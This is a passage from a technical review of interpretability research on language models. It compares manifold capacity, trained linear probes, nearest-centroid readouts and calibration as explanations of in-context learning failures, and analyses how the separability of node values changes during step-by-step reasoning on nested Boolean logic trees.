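A conflict of this kind could produce wrong answers even when the clouds are well separated. For example, the shuffle might turn Joy into Anger, Anger into Fear, and so on in a circle. The model might then give high scores to both Joy and Anger for a joyful sentence, and to both Anger and Fear for an angry one. Small variations would determine which of the two words scored higher, so the answers would look erratic. But each emotion would have its own pair of high scores, so a new linear readout could identify all five.

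The lower capacity with letters is harder to interpret, because it could be either a cause or a result of the model's failure to answer. When the model answers correctly and confidently, its last-token activations move towards different labels for different categories, which pulls the clouds apart. If it can't work out which letter stands for which emotion, the clouds don't get this extra separation. Comparing capacity in the layers before the model starts to prepare its answer would help distinguish cause from result.

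### What the inference leaves open

Kirsanov and colleagues reason by elimination that if capacity is high, the readout is to blame for wrong answers. But some hyperplane can almost always split 500 points in 4,096 dimensions into any two groups, so a better readout for these sentences exists with letters, with the instruction and with no prompt. It is more useful to know whether a readout fitted to some sentences would also work on others. Capacity doesn't measure this directly, and no formula converts it into the accuracy that such a readout would reach.

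"Misaligned readout" also covers several faults. The unembedding layer is the same in good and bad runs, so the runs differ in where the activations lie relative to its fixed directions. Suppose that along the direction from the Fear label to the Joy label, the activations of fearful and joyful sentences form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres two standard deviations apart. If the boundary lies midway, 84% of the answers are right. If another set of examples moves all the activations two standard deviations towards Joy, accuracy drops to 58%, because the model now labels most of the fearful sentences as joyful. The two groups of activations have the same shapes and are as far apart as before, so moving the boundary two standard deviations towards Joy would restore accuracy to 84%.

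Moving the boundary would help little if the label direction were wrong. Neither moving the boundary nor correcting the direction would help if the two labels were in the right order for every sentence but some other word scored higher than both.

### Answers outside the list

An answer counts as correct only if the right label outscores every other word in the vocabulary, so a top-scoring word that isn't one of the five labels counts as wrong. A model that gave every sentence the same label would score 0.2, so a model that used only the five labels would have to do worse than guessing to score below 0.1. In the runs with accuracy below 0.1, it seems more likely that many of the top-scoring words were not labels.

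The prompt may encourage such answers. With one example per emotion, no label appears twice, so a model trained to continue text could reasonably produce a sixth emotion word, such as "Disappointment". With more examples, the labels repeat, which indicates that there are only five. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why accuracy becomes reliable only with more than five examples.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes task recognition, which is identifying the set of possible labels, from task learning, which is matching each text to the right label. It defines both geometrically, using the small subspace spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. An attention head contributes to recognition if its output points into that subspace more than into others. It contributes to learning if the part of its output within the subspace points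 from the wrong labels towards the right one. A model that answered "Disappointment" to a sad sentence might have learned a good deal about the sentence and failed only at task recognition.

Sorting the errors would show how common this is. For tasks such as marking the names in a text, *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) separates responses in the wrong format, responses with a category outside the allowed list, and responses that have the right format and an allowed category but may still be wrong. Kirsanov and colleagues could check for something similar by comparing only the scores of the five labels. This would need no new classifier, and no new runs of the model if they kept the final activations.

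### A trained classifier on the same activations

Yang and colleagues make the distinction between separability and alignment precise. For two labels, let S* be the largest share of activations that any hyperplane through the origin can put on the correct side. The model's accuracy can't exceed S*. It reaches S* if one of the two labels always outscores every other word (output alignment) and the difference between the two labels' unembedding vectors points in the direction that best separates the activations (directional alignment).

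In practice this bound is usually 1, for the reason given above. They used at most 1,000 test inputs, far fewer than the 8,192 dimensions of the activations in their main model, Llama 2 70B. They therefore trained a logistic classifier, a standard linear readout, on half of the activations and tested it on the other half. This test measures how well a new readout works on new inputs, which the capacity study did not measure.

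On average over six datasets, the classifier did nearly as well on activations from prompts without demonstrations as on those from prompts with eight. The model's own accuracy was about 81% with demonstrations but 80 percentage points lower, or close to zero, without them. Even without demonstrations, the activations contained much of what the task required, but the unembedding layer did not turn it into correct answers.

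An accuracy near zero also suggests that the model is answering with words outside the list of labels. The datasets have between two and six labels, so always giving the same label would score far higher. The prompts without demonstrations never mention the labels. In one of them, a sentence is followed by "Type:" and only "subjective" or "objective" counts as correct, which few human readers would guess. This contrast is therefore strong evidence for a failure of output alignment, but weaker evidence about direction.

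Direction was measured separately. One measure is the distance between the means of two categories along the difference of their label vectors, in standard deviations. Another is the share of total variance along that direction. These measures rose sharply in the later layers with demonstrations, and much less without them. Going from 4 to 24 demonstrations barely changed separability but steadily improved alignment, as did choosing examples similar to the test input. Replacing the labels with symbols such as @ and # lowered accuracy and weakened the rise in alignment.

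The last result differs from the one with letters, where capacity itself fell. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy they found to alignment, but their separability score may miss a change that capacity would show. For tasks with more than two labels, they train a classifier for each pair of categories and average the results. Telling two categories apart is easier than picking one out of six, so this method makes the activations look somewhat more separable than they are.

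They also switched off selected attention heads in the model. Induction heads find earlier places in the prompt that resemble the current one and copy what came next, which in these prompts is a label. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Effect on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | |
| Top 10% of induction heads | 2.5% | alignment collapses, separability largely intact |
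| Top 10% of previous-token heads | 33.1% | separability falls substantially |
| As many random heads | 79.1% | negligible |

Without induction heads, a new classifier could still tell the categories apart, yet almost all the model's answers were wrong. This result is better evidence than a comparison of prompts because the prompts stayed the same. It shows that high separability and very low accuracy can occur together for the reason Kirsanov and colleagues propose, but not that unlucky examples disrupt the same heads.

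### Centroids and calibration

Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, made a similar comparison with an even simpler readout. They took 16 labelled inputs per category, ran each with demonstrations in front, and averaged the final activations of the last token to get one centroid per category. They then assigned each new input to the nearest centroid. For an activation x and two centroids $c_1$ and $c_2$, the first is nearer when

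$$x\cdot(c_1-c_2) > \tfrac12\left(\|c_1\|^2-\|c_2\|^2\right).$$

This is a linear readout of the same form as the model's own, which outputs the first label when $x\cdot(u_1-u_2)>0$. The two differ only in the boundary's direction and offset. In this study the model's readout selected only among the label words, so answers outside the list don't contribute to the difference.

The comparison also included calibration, an established remedy for models that favour certain labels regardless of the input. Contextual calibration gives the model an empty input after the demonstrations, records the probability of each label, and divides later probabilities by these values. Batch calibration subtracts each label's average probability over real inputs. Cho and colleagues describe contextual calibration as rotating the boundary, but this seems to be a mistake. If we multiply the probabilities of two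 labels by $A_1$ and $A_2$, the first wins when

$$x\cdot(u_1-u_2) > \log\frac{A_2}{A_1},$$

because each probability is proportional to the exponential of the label's score. The direction stays the same and only the offset changes. With two labels, this is also true of batch calibration. Comparing calibration with centroids therefore helps tell a wrong offset from a wrong direction.

The scores below are macro F1 scores, in percent, for the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, with every category counted equally.

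| Dataset | Examples | Label words | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 4 | 69.3 | 90.9 | 86.6 | 92.3 |
| Emotions in tweets | 4 | 29.3 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 48.5 |
| AG News | 8 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 17.6 | 59.2 |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 8 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 51.9 | 55.8 |
| Average of ten datasets | 4 | 38.3 | 42.0 | 44.0 | 60.0 |

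The direction between the words "positive" and "negative" separated film reviews nearly as well as the direction between the centroids, but the boundary was in the wrong place. The model's score of 8 on AG News is about what it would get by giving every item the same label. Calibration barely helped there, although a rule based on centroids could sort most of the items. The gap was similar but smaller for the tweets, which are closest to the emotion task.

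In the entailment task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, a better readout hardly helps. Classifying by centroids scored only 56%, while guessing between the two answers would score about 50%. Either the final activations contain little information about entailment, or finding it takes a more complicated readout. Misalignment is therefore not the only reason for wrong answers, and some failures probably begin in the representation.

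Results on TREC, one of the public datasets in the capacity study, favour the readout explanation. With four demonstrations, Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model in that study, scored 16.8 with its label words, at most 20.3 after calibration, and 71.6 with centroids. All six models tested scored between 13 and 23 with label words and between 56 and 76 with centroids. However, on a hate speech dataset where 87% of the examples belong to one category, Llama 3 8B did slightly worse with centroids than with label words.

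Cho and colleagues also computed centroids from the probabilities of every word in the vocabulary. On TREC, this raised the score of Llama 3 8B from 16.8 to 46.1. The probabilities of words outside the list therefore indicate a question's category quite well, just as "Disappointment" would indicate sadness if a model gave that answer mainly to sad sentences.

The centroids use extra labelled data, which could have given them an unfair advantage. But in a test on a smaller model, OPT-2.7B, centroids built from a single labelled input per category still beat the label words, even when the researchers gave the model as many extra demonstrations.

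### Sensitivity to order and wording

Cho and colleagues ran an experiment close to the case of the unlucky examples. Using Llama 2 and the film reviews, they tried every order of a fixed set of four demonstrations. They also tried seven prompt templates and different proportions of positive and negative examples. The scores from label words varied much more than those from centroids, which stayed high throughout. Changing the prompt therefore affected the answers far more than it affected how well a simple linear rule could sort the activations.

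This agrees with what Kirsanov and colleagues inferred from the flat capacity curves. However, calibration worked best on film reviews, so much of the instability there could come from the offset. For instance, the order of the examples might shift all the activations towards the last one's label. This may not hold for five emotions, where more label directions have to fit.

No single set of label directions is likely to fit every dataset. The researchers tested this by applying one dataset's centroids to another dataset with the same labels (positive, neutral and negative). Centroids borrowed between restaurant and laptop reviews scored 21 to 29 points higher than the label words, while a dataset's own centroids scored 37 to 39 points higher. For other pairs, such as restaurant reviews and financial news, the gain was always below 10 points and sometimes negative. The activations for "positive"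 evidently lie in different places in different datasets, even though the word's unembedding vector stays the same.

### Whether demonstrations improve the clouds or the fit

The two direct comparisons agree that the unembedding layer often wastes information that a simple linear readout can use. They are not fully independent, because Hakaze Cho and Naoya Inoue worked on both. They also disagree about what demonstrations do. Yang and colleagues report that examples mainly improve alignment. In the centroid study, examples made the categories easier to separate. For Llama 2, the average centroid score rose from 46.5 without examples to 53.8 with one and 60.0 with four, then slipped to 58.3 with eight. (For GPT-2 XL, the oldest model, it stayed between 47 and 49.)

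Cho and colleagues also measured how much the categories overlap along the direction that each readout uses. For two equally common categories, the error rate is at least half this overlap, wherever the boundary is. In OPT-2.7B, the overlap along the label directions stayed high as they added examples, while the overlap along the centroid directions fell considerably. The activations within each category drew closer together. The centroids did too, but less strongly and less persistently. This agrees with Kirsanov and colleagues' finding that capacity rose with demonstrations.

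The choice of readout probably explains part of the disagreement, as the choice of measure does for capacity. A trained classifier can use small but consistent differences between categories, while nearest-centroid classification works well only if the differences are large compared with the variation within each category. Examples could therefore raise the centroid score by enlarging differences that the trained classifier could already detect.

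Scoring rules probably explain another part. Accuracy rose by about 80 points with demonstrations when any word in the vocabulary could be chosen as the answer, while Llama 2's average score rose only from 29.9 to 39.2 with eight examples when the choice was limited to the label words. The two gains are not strictly comparable because the models, datasets and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the improvement in alignment consists of learning which words are acceptable answers.

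Neither study computed capacity or used the prompts of Kirsanov and colleagues, so their failed runs still need a separate test. The final activations of one such run would be enough. If choosing the highest of the five label scores restored accuracy, the model was mostly answering with words outside the list. If restoring accuracy also required adding a separate offset to each label's score, fitted on other sentences, the examples had biased the model towards certain emotions. If only new directions helped, such as those between centroids, the unembedding layer would be misaligned in the sense that Kirsanov and colleagues intended. They recommend comparing independently trained classifiers with the unembedding layer as a next step.

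## Capacity and trained probes during step-by-step reasoning

Manifold capacity can drop almost to chance while a trained probe still identifies the category correctly from the same activations. Chun and colleagues observed this in a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Logic trees and eligibility checks

Their main task is to evaluate a nested logical expression such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)), where "xor" gives True if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Such an expression forms a tree. Each node at the bottom combines two given truth values, and each higher node combines the results of the two nodes directly below it, called its children, until one value remains. The researchers generated 256 trees of depth 5, each with 31 nodes. Half of the trees evaluate to True.

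The prompt tells the model to solve the nodes in numerical order and in a fixed format. For each node, the model writes a header, a line starting with "Logic:" that contains the operation, and a line starting with "Result:" that contains the value. Node 19 combines its child nodes, 5 and 6, so the model solves twelve other nodes between node 6 and node 19.

Chun and colleagues stored the activation at the last token of each of these three markers, which all come before the node's value. At the word "True", the clouds would be separable just because the words differ. At any marker, one can group the 256 activations by the correct value of any node, whether or not the model has solved that node yet. Each grouping has two categories, so α = 2/N*, with a chance level of about 0.016.

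In a second task, the model reads a short description of an applicant and checks four criteria, such as a minimum age or credit score. It then combines the results into two groups and a final decision, for a total of seven nodes. One version uses a fixed format, and another lets the model phrase its reasoning freely.

The main model was Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, which has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. The researchers repeated parts of the study with two sizes of Qwen2.5 and with gpt-oss-20b.

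| Task | Model | Final answer right | Every node right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic trees | Ministral 3 8B | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Logic trees | Qwen2.5 14B | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| Logic trees | gpt-oss-20b | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Eligibility, fixed format | Ministral 3 8B | 100% | 100% |
| Eligibility, free wording | Ministral 3 8B | 83.2% | 77.0% |
| Eligibility, free wording | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 43.4% |

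When Ministral had to answer the logic problems immediately, it got 59% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore needs the written steps to solve the task.

### Capacity before and after each answer

In layer 20, the capacity for a node starts to rise around its header and peaks at "Result:", just before the model writes the value. It then falls nearly to chance level. When the model reaches the parent node, the capacity for both children rises again, to a lower peak. The pattern also appeared in the eligibility task and in the other models. It appeared even in Qwen2.5 7B, where most responses contained at least one wrong value. Because the labels record the correct values, such errors put points in the wrong cloud and should lower capacity.

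Capacity rises first in layers 13 to 15, at the header and "Logic:", and has risen in all layers by "Result:". Afterwards, capacity for the node just solved stays elevated in the early layers but drops in the middle layers and stays low in the later ones.

We would expect a peak at "Result:" in any model that answers correctly, because the model computes the next word from that token's activation. Chun and colleagues see the peak as evidence of active computation rather than text that imitates reasoning. The poor accuracy without written steps is stronger evidence of active computation.

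The second rise is more informative, but it might only mean that the model is about to write the children's values again, since a parent's "Logic:" line normally includes them. The researchers therefore had the model leave these values out and, in a stricter version, replace the whole expression with fifteen asterisks. The capacity for the children still rose. However, the model could still have copied each child's value from that child's "Result:" line further up.

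The parent's value also partly predicts the child's. If the inputs are true half the time and the three operators are equally common, a parent has the same value as a given child in two thirds of cases, so the child's value becomes somewhat separable as the parent's does. We extend Gardner's integral as for unbalanced labels and find that this effect would lower N* from 128 to about 119 in otherwise unstructured activations, which raises capacity by only 8%.

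The directions of the separating hyperplanes are also evidence against this explanation. While the model computes a parent's value, the direction that separates the left child's values is nearly the same throughout the tree, and so is the direction for the right child. These two directions point slightly away from each other, but they would tend to align if both merely reflected the parent's value. Chun and colleagues infer that the model applies the same local rule at every node.

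They also found a correlation of 0.723 between the capacity for a child and the attention from the parent's tokens to the child's result, using the highest attention score among the heads and token pairs they examined. They suggest that the model preferentially attends to results that are still linearly separable. However, they measured the child's capacity at the parent's own tokens, where attention delivers the information it collects. Stronger attention could therefore be making the child's value more separable there, rather than the reverse.

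### How probe accuracy can stay high

Chun and colleagues also trained two kinds of linear probe, hard-margin support vector machines and logistic classifiers. Probe accuracy and capacity peaked at about the same time, but accuracy stayed above 90% while the model solved the next two nodes, when capacity was already close to chance.

For example, suppose True and False are centered at +3 and −3 on one axis of a 100-dimensional space, with random noise of standard deviation 1 along every axis. A classifier that uses only that axis is right 99.9% of the time. If we then project everything onto 10 random dimensions, the projection keeps about a tenth of the squared distance between the classes. Their centers end up at about ±3√0.1, or ±0.95, while the noise in each dimension still has a standard deviation of 1. Even the best classifier is then right only about 83% of the time.

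A trained probe can search for a direction that separates the categories, whereas capacity is computed from projections chosen without knowledge of that direction. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes best-case separability, which a support vector machine assesses in the full space, from average-case separability, which capacity assesses over random subspaces.

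We can repeat the calculation with 256 points and 4,096 dimensions, as in the reasoning study. If the classes lie at ±d on one axis, N* is the value of n that solves

$$\frac{n}{256}=\min_b\left\langle\left(z-b\,(\mu_n+z')\right)_+^2\right\rangle,\qquad \mu_n=d\sqrt{\frac{n}{4096}},$$

where z and z′ are independent standard normal numbers and negative values in the bracket count as zero. For the probe, take the difference between the two class averages in a training set of 200 examples. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, the accuracy of this probe on new points is about

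$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\sqrt{d^2+4096/200}}\right).$$

| Class positions | Best possible accuracy | Probe accuracy | N* | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 100% | 100% | 56 | 0.036 |
| ±3 | 99.9% | 95% | 110 | 0.018 |
| ±1 | 84% | 59% | 126 | 0.016 |

When the classes move from ±10 to ±3, capacity falls from more than twice the chance level to just above it, but the probe's accuracy falls by only five percentage points. Something similar could explain the measurements in the reasoning study. After the model has solved a node, the difference between True and False may shrink relative to other variation but remain consistent enough for a probe to detect.

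Real activations vary much less evenly across directions than this noise. In the reasoning study, their participation ratio stayed around 10. But a few directions with very large variance can make the ratio this low even when thousands of weaker directions remain, and the calculation can then apply to the weaker ones.

Capacity therefore reflects how prominent a distinction is, and probe accuracy reflects whether a classifier can find it with the available examples.

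### Whether later layers need high capacity

Chun and colleagues propose that probe accuracy indicates whether information is still present (retention), while capacity indicates whether the model has arranged that information for use in a computation (readiness). On their account, the model makes a result separable when a computation requires it, then rotates it out of the working subspace to make room for the next result.

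The directions that separate a node's values during its own computation are mostly perpendicular to those that separate them during its parent's, so the representation changes direction. Rotation alone can't explain the fall in capacity, because capacity stays the same when all the activations rotate together. The difference between the classes must also shrink relative to other variation, or the clouds of activations must change in some other way.

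Low capacity for node 19 at the header of node 20 may simply mean that attention brought in little information about node 19. Every token has its own residual stream, so in that case the model would not have had to clear out the old result.

The study doesn't show that later layers need high capacity to use a result. High capacity would matter for a layer that read the residual stream through random weights, but training can fit a layer's weights to one specific direction. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found such connections in GPT-2 small. In a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", some attention heads use single directions in a 768-dimensional space to signal to a later head which name to avoid. Removing one of these directions from a head usually weakened the signal by 7% to 14%, and moving a head's output along one was enough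 to switch which name the later head attended to.

A direction can be important to a model even if the model's activations don't vary much along it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of six models to find a two-dimensional subspace in each. Deleting that subspace destroyed 82% to 96% of the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. These subspaces differed from the ones that principal component analysis finds, which contain the directions of greatest variance.

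Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe an even clearer case. A small network was trained to output two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and it output both perfectly on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. Both were read out by the same kind of linear readout, so the hard feature was just as usable as the easy one.

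Some evidence supports the idea that space runs short. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had trouble recalling an item from a list when many items shared a three-dimensional subspace. But the full residual stream has ample room, as it did for emotions, topics and intents. If each of the 31 nodes had its own perpendicular axis, with no other variation, every node's capacity would be at least 2/31, or 0.065, about four times the chance level. A shortage is more plausible in the two directions that the model seems to reuse for left and right children.

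Testing whether a model uses information requires an intervention. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from these activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) also reports variables that probes can decode but the model does not use.

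The direction of a successful probe can also be misleading. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into simpler features and removed some of them from the model's activations. Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing features chosen partly by how active they were.

Information can also be present at the last layer without determining the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases where a model had picked the wrong candidate from its prompt. In one setting, the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. This supports distinguishing the information available to a model from the information it uses, but does not show that raising capacity would have corrected the answers.

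One could test readiness directly by reducing a child's capacity while the model computes the parent. The intervention would shrink the difference between True and False along the child's direction, for example from ±10 to ±3, without reversing it. If the parent's answers stayed correct, the high capacity would not have been necessary for computing them. Reversing the difference would check whether the direction affects those answers.

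### Control tasks and overfitting

Chun and colleagues favor capacity partly because probes can reach high accuracy even on random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this problem. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing the words and memorizing their tags.

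A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was slightly more accurate but much more able to memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's real-task and control scores its selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

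*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control, so memorising becomes the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that success on the control depends on the representation as well as the probe, because accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model.

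This last point also applies to capacity, even though capacity uses no trained probe. Just before "Result:", Ministral has usually written an expression such as "True or False". With three operators and four pairs of values, only 12 expressions are possible. If the activations formed 12 tight clusters, one for each expression, and the expressions were labeled True or False at random, N* would be about 6. Capacity would then be about 0.33, some 20 times the chance level, whether or not the model had evaluated anything.

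To check for this, a control could assign a random truth value to each of the 12 expressions and recompute capacity. Shuffling the labels among the 256 problems would not reveal it, because that would also give different labels to points in the same cluster. Ministral's nearly perfect answers show that the evaluated result is available at the last layer, so this control would be most useful at earlier layers and markers.

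*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a related control for probes on written reasoning. A probe might predict a label just from a state's position in the text, so the study shuffled labels only among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

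Position can't help in the Boolean task, because all 256 activations come from the same marker of the same node, but the operator can. With evenly distributed inputs, "and" gives False three times in four and "or" gives True three times in four, so a probe that recognised only the operator could be right two thirds of the time. This is well below the reported 90%, but shuffling labels only among problems with the same operator would give a fairer baseline for both measures.

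*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing results with those from null models, such as networks with random weights. This would be especially helpful for markers after the answer, because even in an untrained network, attention could bring in traces of the word "True" from the line above. Some separability at these markers might therefore require no learned computation.

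The probe can also overfit. In 4,096 dimensions, a hard-margin support vector machine can separate almost any labelling of 256 points, so only its accuracy on held-out problems is informative. If a fifth of the problems were held out, the test set would contain 51, and an accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of about four percentage points. This may be one reason the probe results were noisier than the capacity results, which use every point.

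### Separating a sample and generalising

Capacity is computed from every point, so it also has no held-out error. A single capacity value can't show how a probe's accuracy depends on the number of training examples. In the example with classes at ±3 in 4,096 dimensions, the 256 points have a capacity of 0.018. A probe based on class averages would classify about 73% of new points correctly after training on 20 examples and 95% after 200, and would approach 99.9% with unlimited data.

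*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024) develops a theory of this kind of error. It covers groups of yes-or-no tasks that depend on the same underlying variables, such as the size, shape and orientation of an object. The readout is again the difference between class averages. Under certain conditions, its average error on new examples depends on four properties of the activations, and increasing any of them lowers the error.

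| Property | What a high value means | Effect with unlimited training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-latent correlation | activity responds strongly to the underlying variables | disappears |
| Dimension | activity spreads over many directions | disappears |
| Signal-signal factorisation | different variables have perpendicular directions and similar variance | remains |
| Signal-noise factorisation | unrelated variation avoids those directions | remains |

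Capacity usually rises when each category's cloud has fewer dimensions. But in the theory of generalisation, higher dimension helps, all else being equal, because less of the unrelated variation falls along any one direction. Dimension in that theory describes all the activity together, not the spread within one category.

According to the theory, the best arrangement compresses the less informative variables when examples are scarce and expands them when examples are plentiful. John (2026), in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, reports that artificial networks and recordings from rats as they learned followed the predicted trends. Valeria Fascianelli, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, doubts that the theory will apply to all complex tasks. In The Transmitter's *Error equation predicts brain's ability to generalize*, she points to tasks that involve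 finding hidden rules, where dimension may shrink over time.

Image networks can separate familiar categories well but be less useful for recognising new ones. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues trained many networks to similar accuracy on ten categories, froze them, and trained linear probes to recognise other categories. Networks whose clouds for the original categories had a lower effective dimension tended to do worse on the new ones, even though lower dimension favours higher capacity. A lower utility rate Ψ, which reduces capacity, also predicted worse results.

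The researchers then compared pairs of publicly available networks with the same architecture but different training. Effective dimension and utility together correctly predicted which network would transfer better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while accuracy on the original categories did so in only 37%. In one pair, the newer version of RegNet recognised the original categories better than the older version (79.7% against 77.0%), but it had a lower effective dimension (9.2 against 11.4) and was less accurate on models of cars (40.5% against 54.0%).

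Capacity can still correlate strongly with probe accuracy when researchers compute it for the new categories themselves, as Chou and colleagues found in their study of feature learning. In the study of transfer, however, ordinary test accuracy best predicted performance on corrupted images of the original categories. Results about new categories therefore don't necessarily apply to new examples of old ones, and neither result comes from language models.

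In the reasoning study, the hyperplane directions indicate generalisation better than capacity does. The directions for left children are similar throughout the tree, so a probe trained on the left child of one parent may also work for the left children of other parents. Training the probe at some nodes and testing it at the rest would measure this directly.
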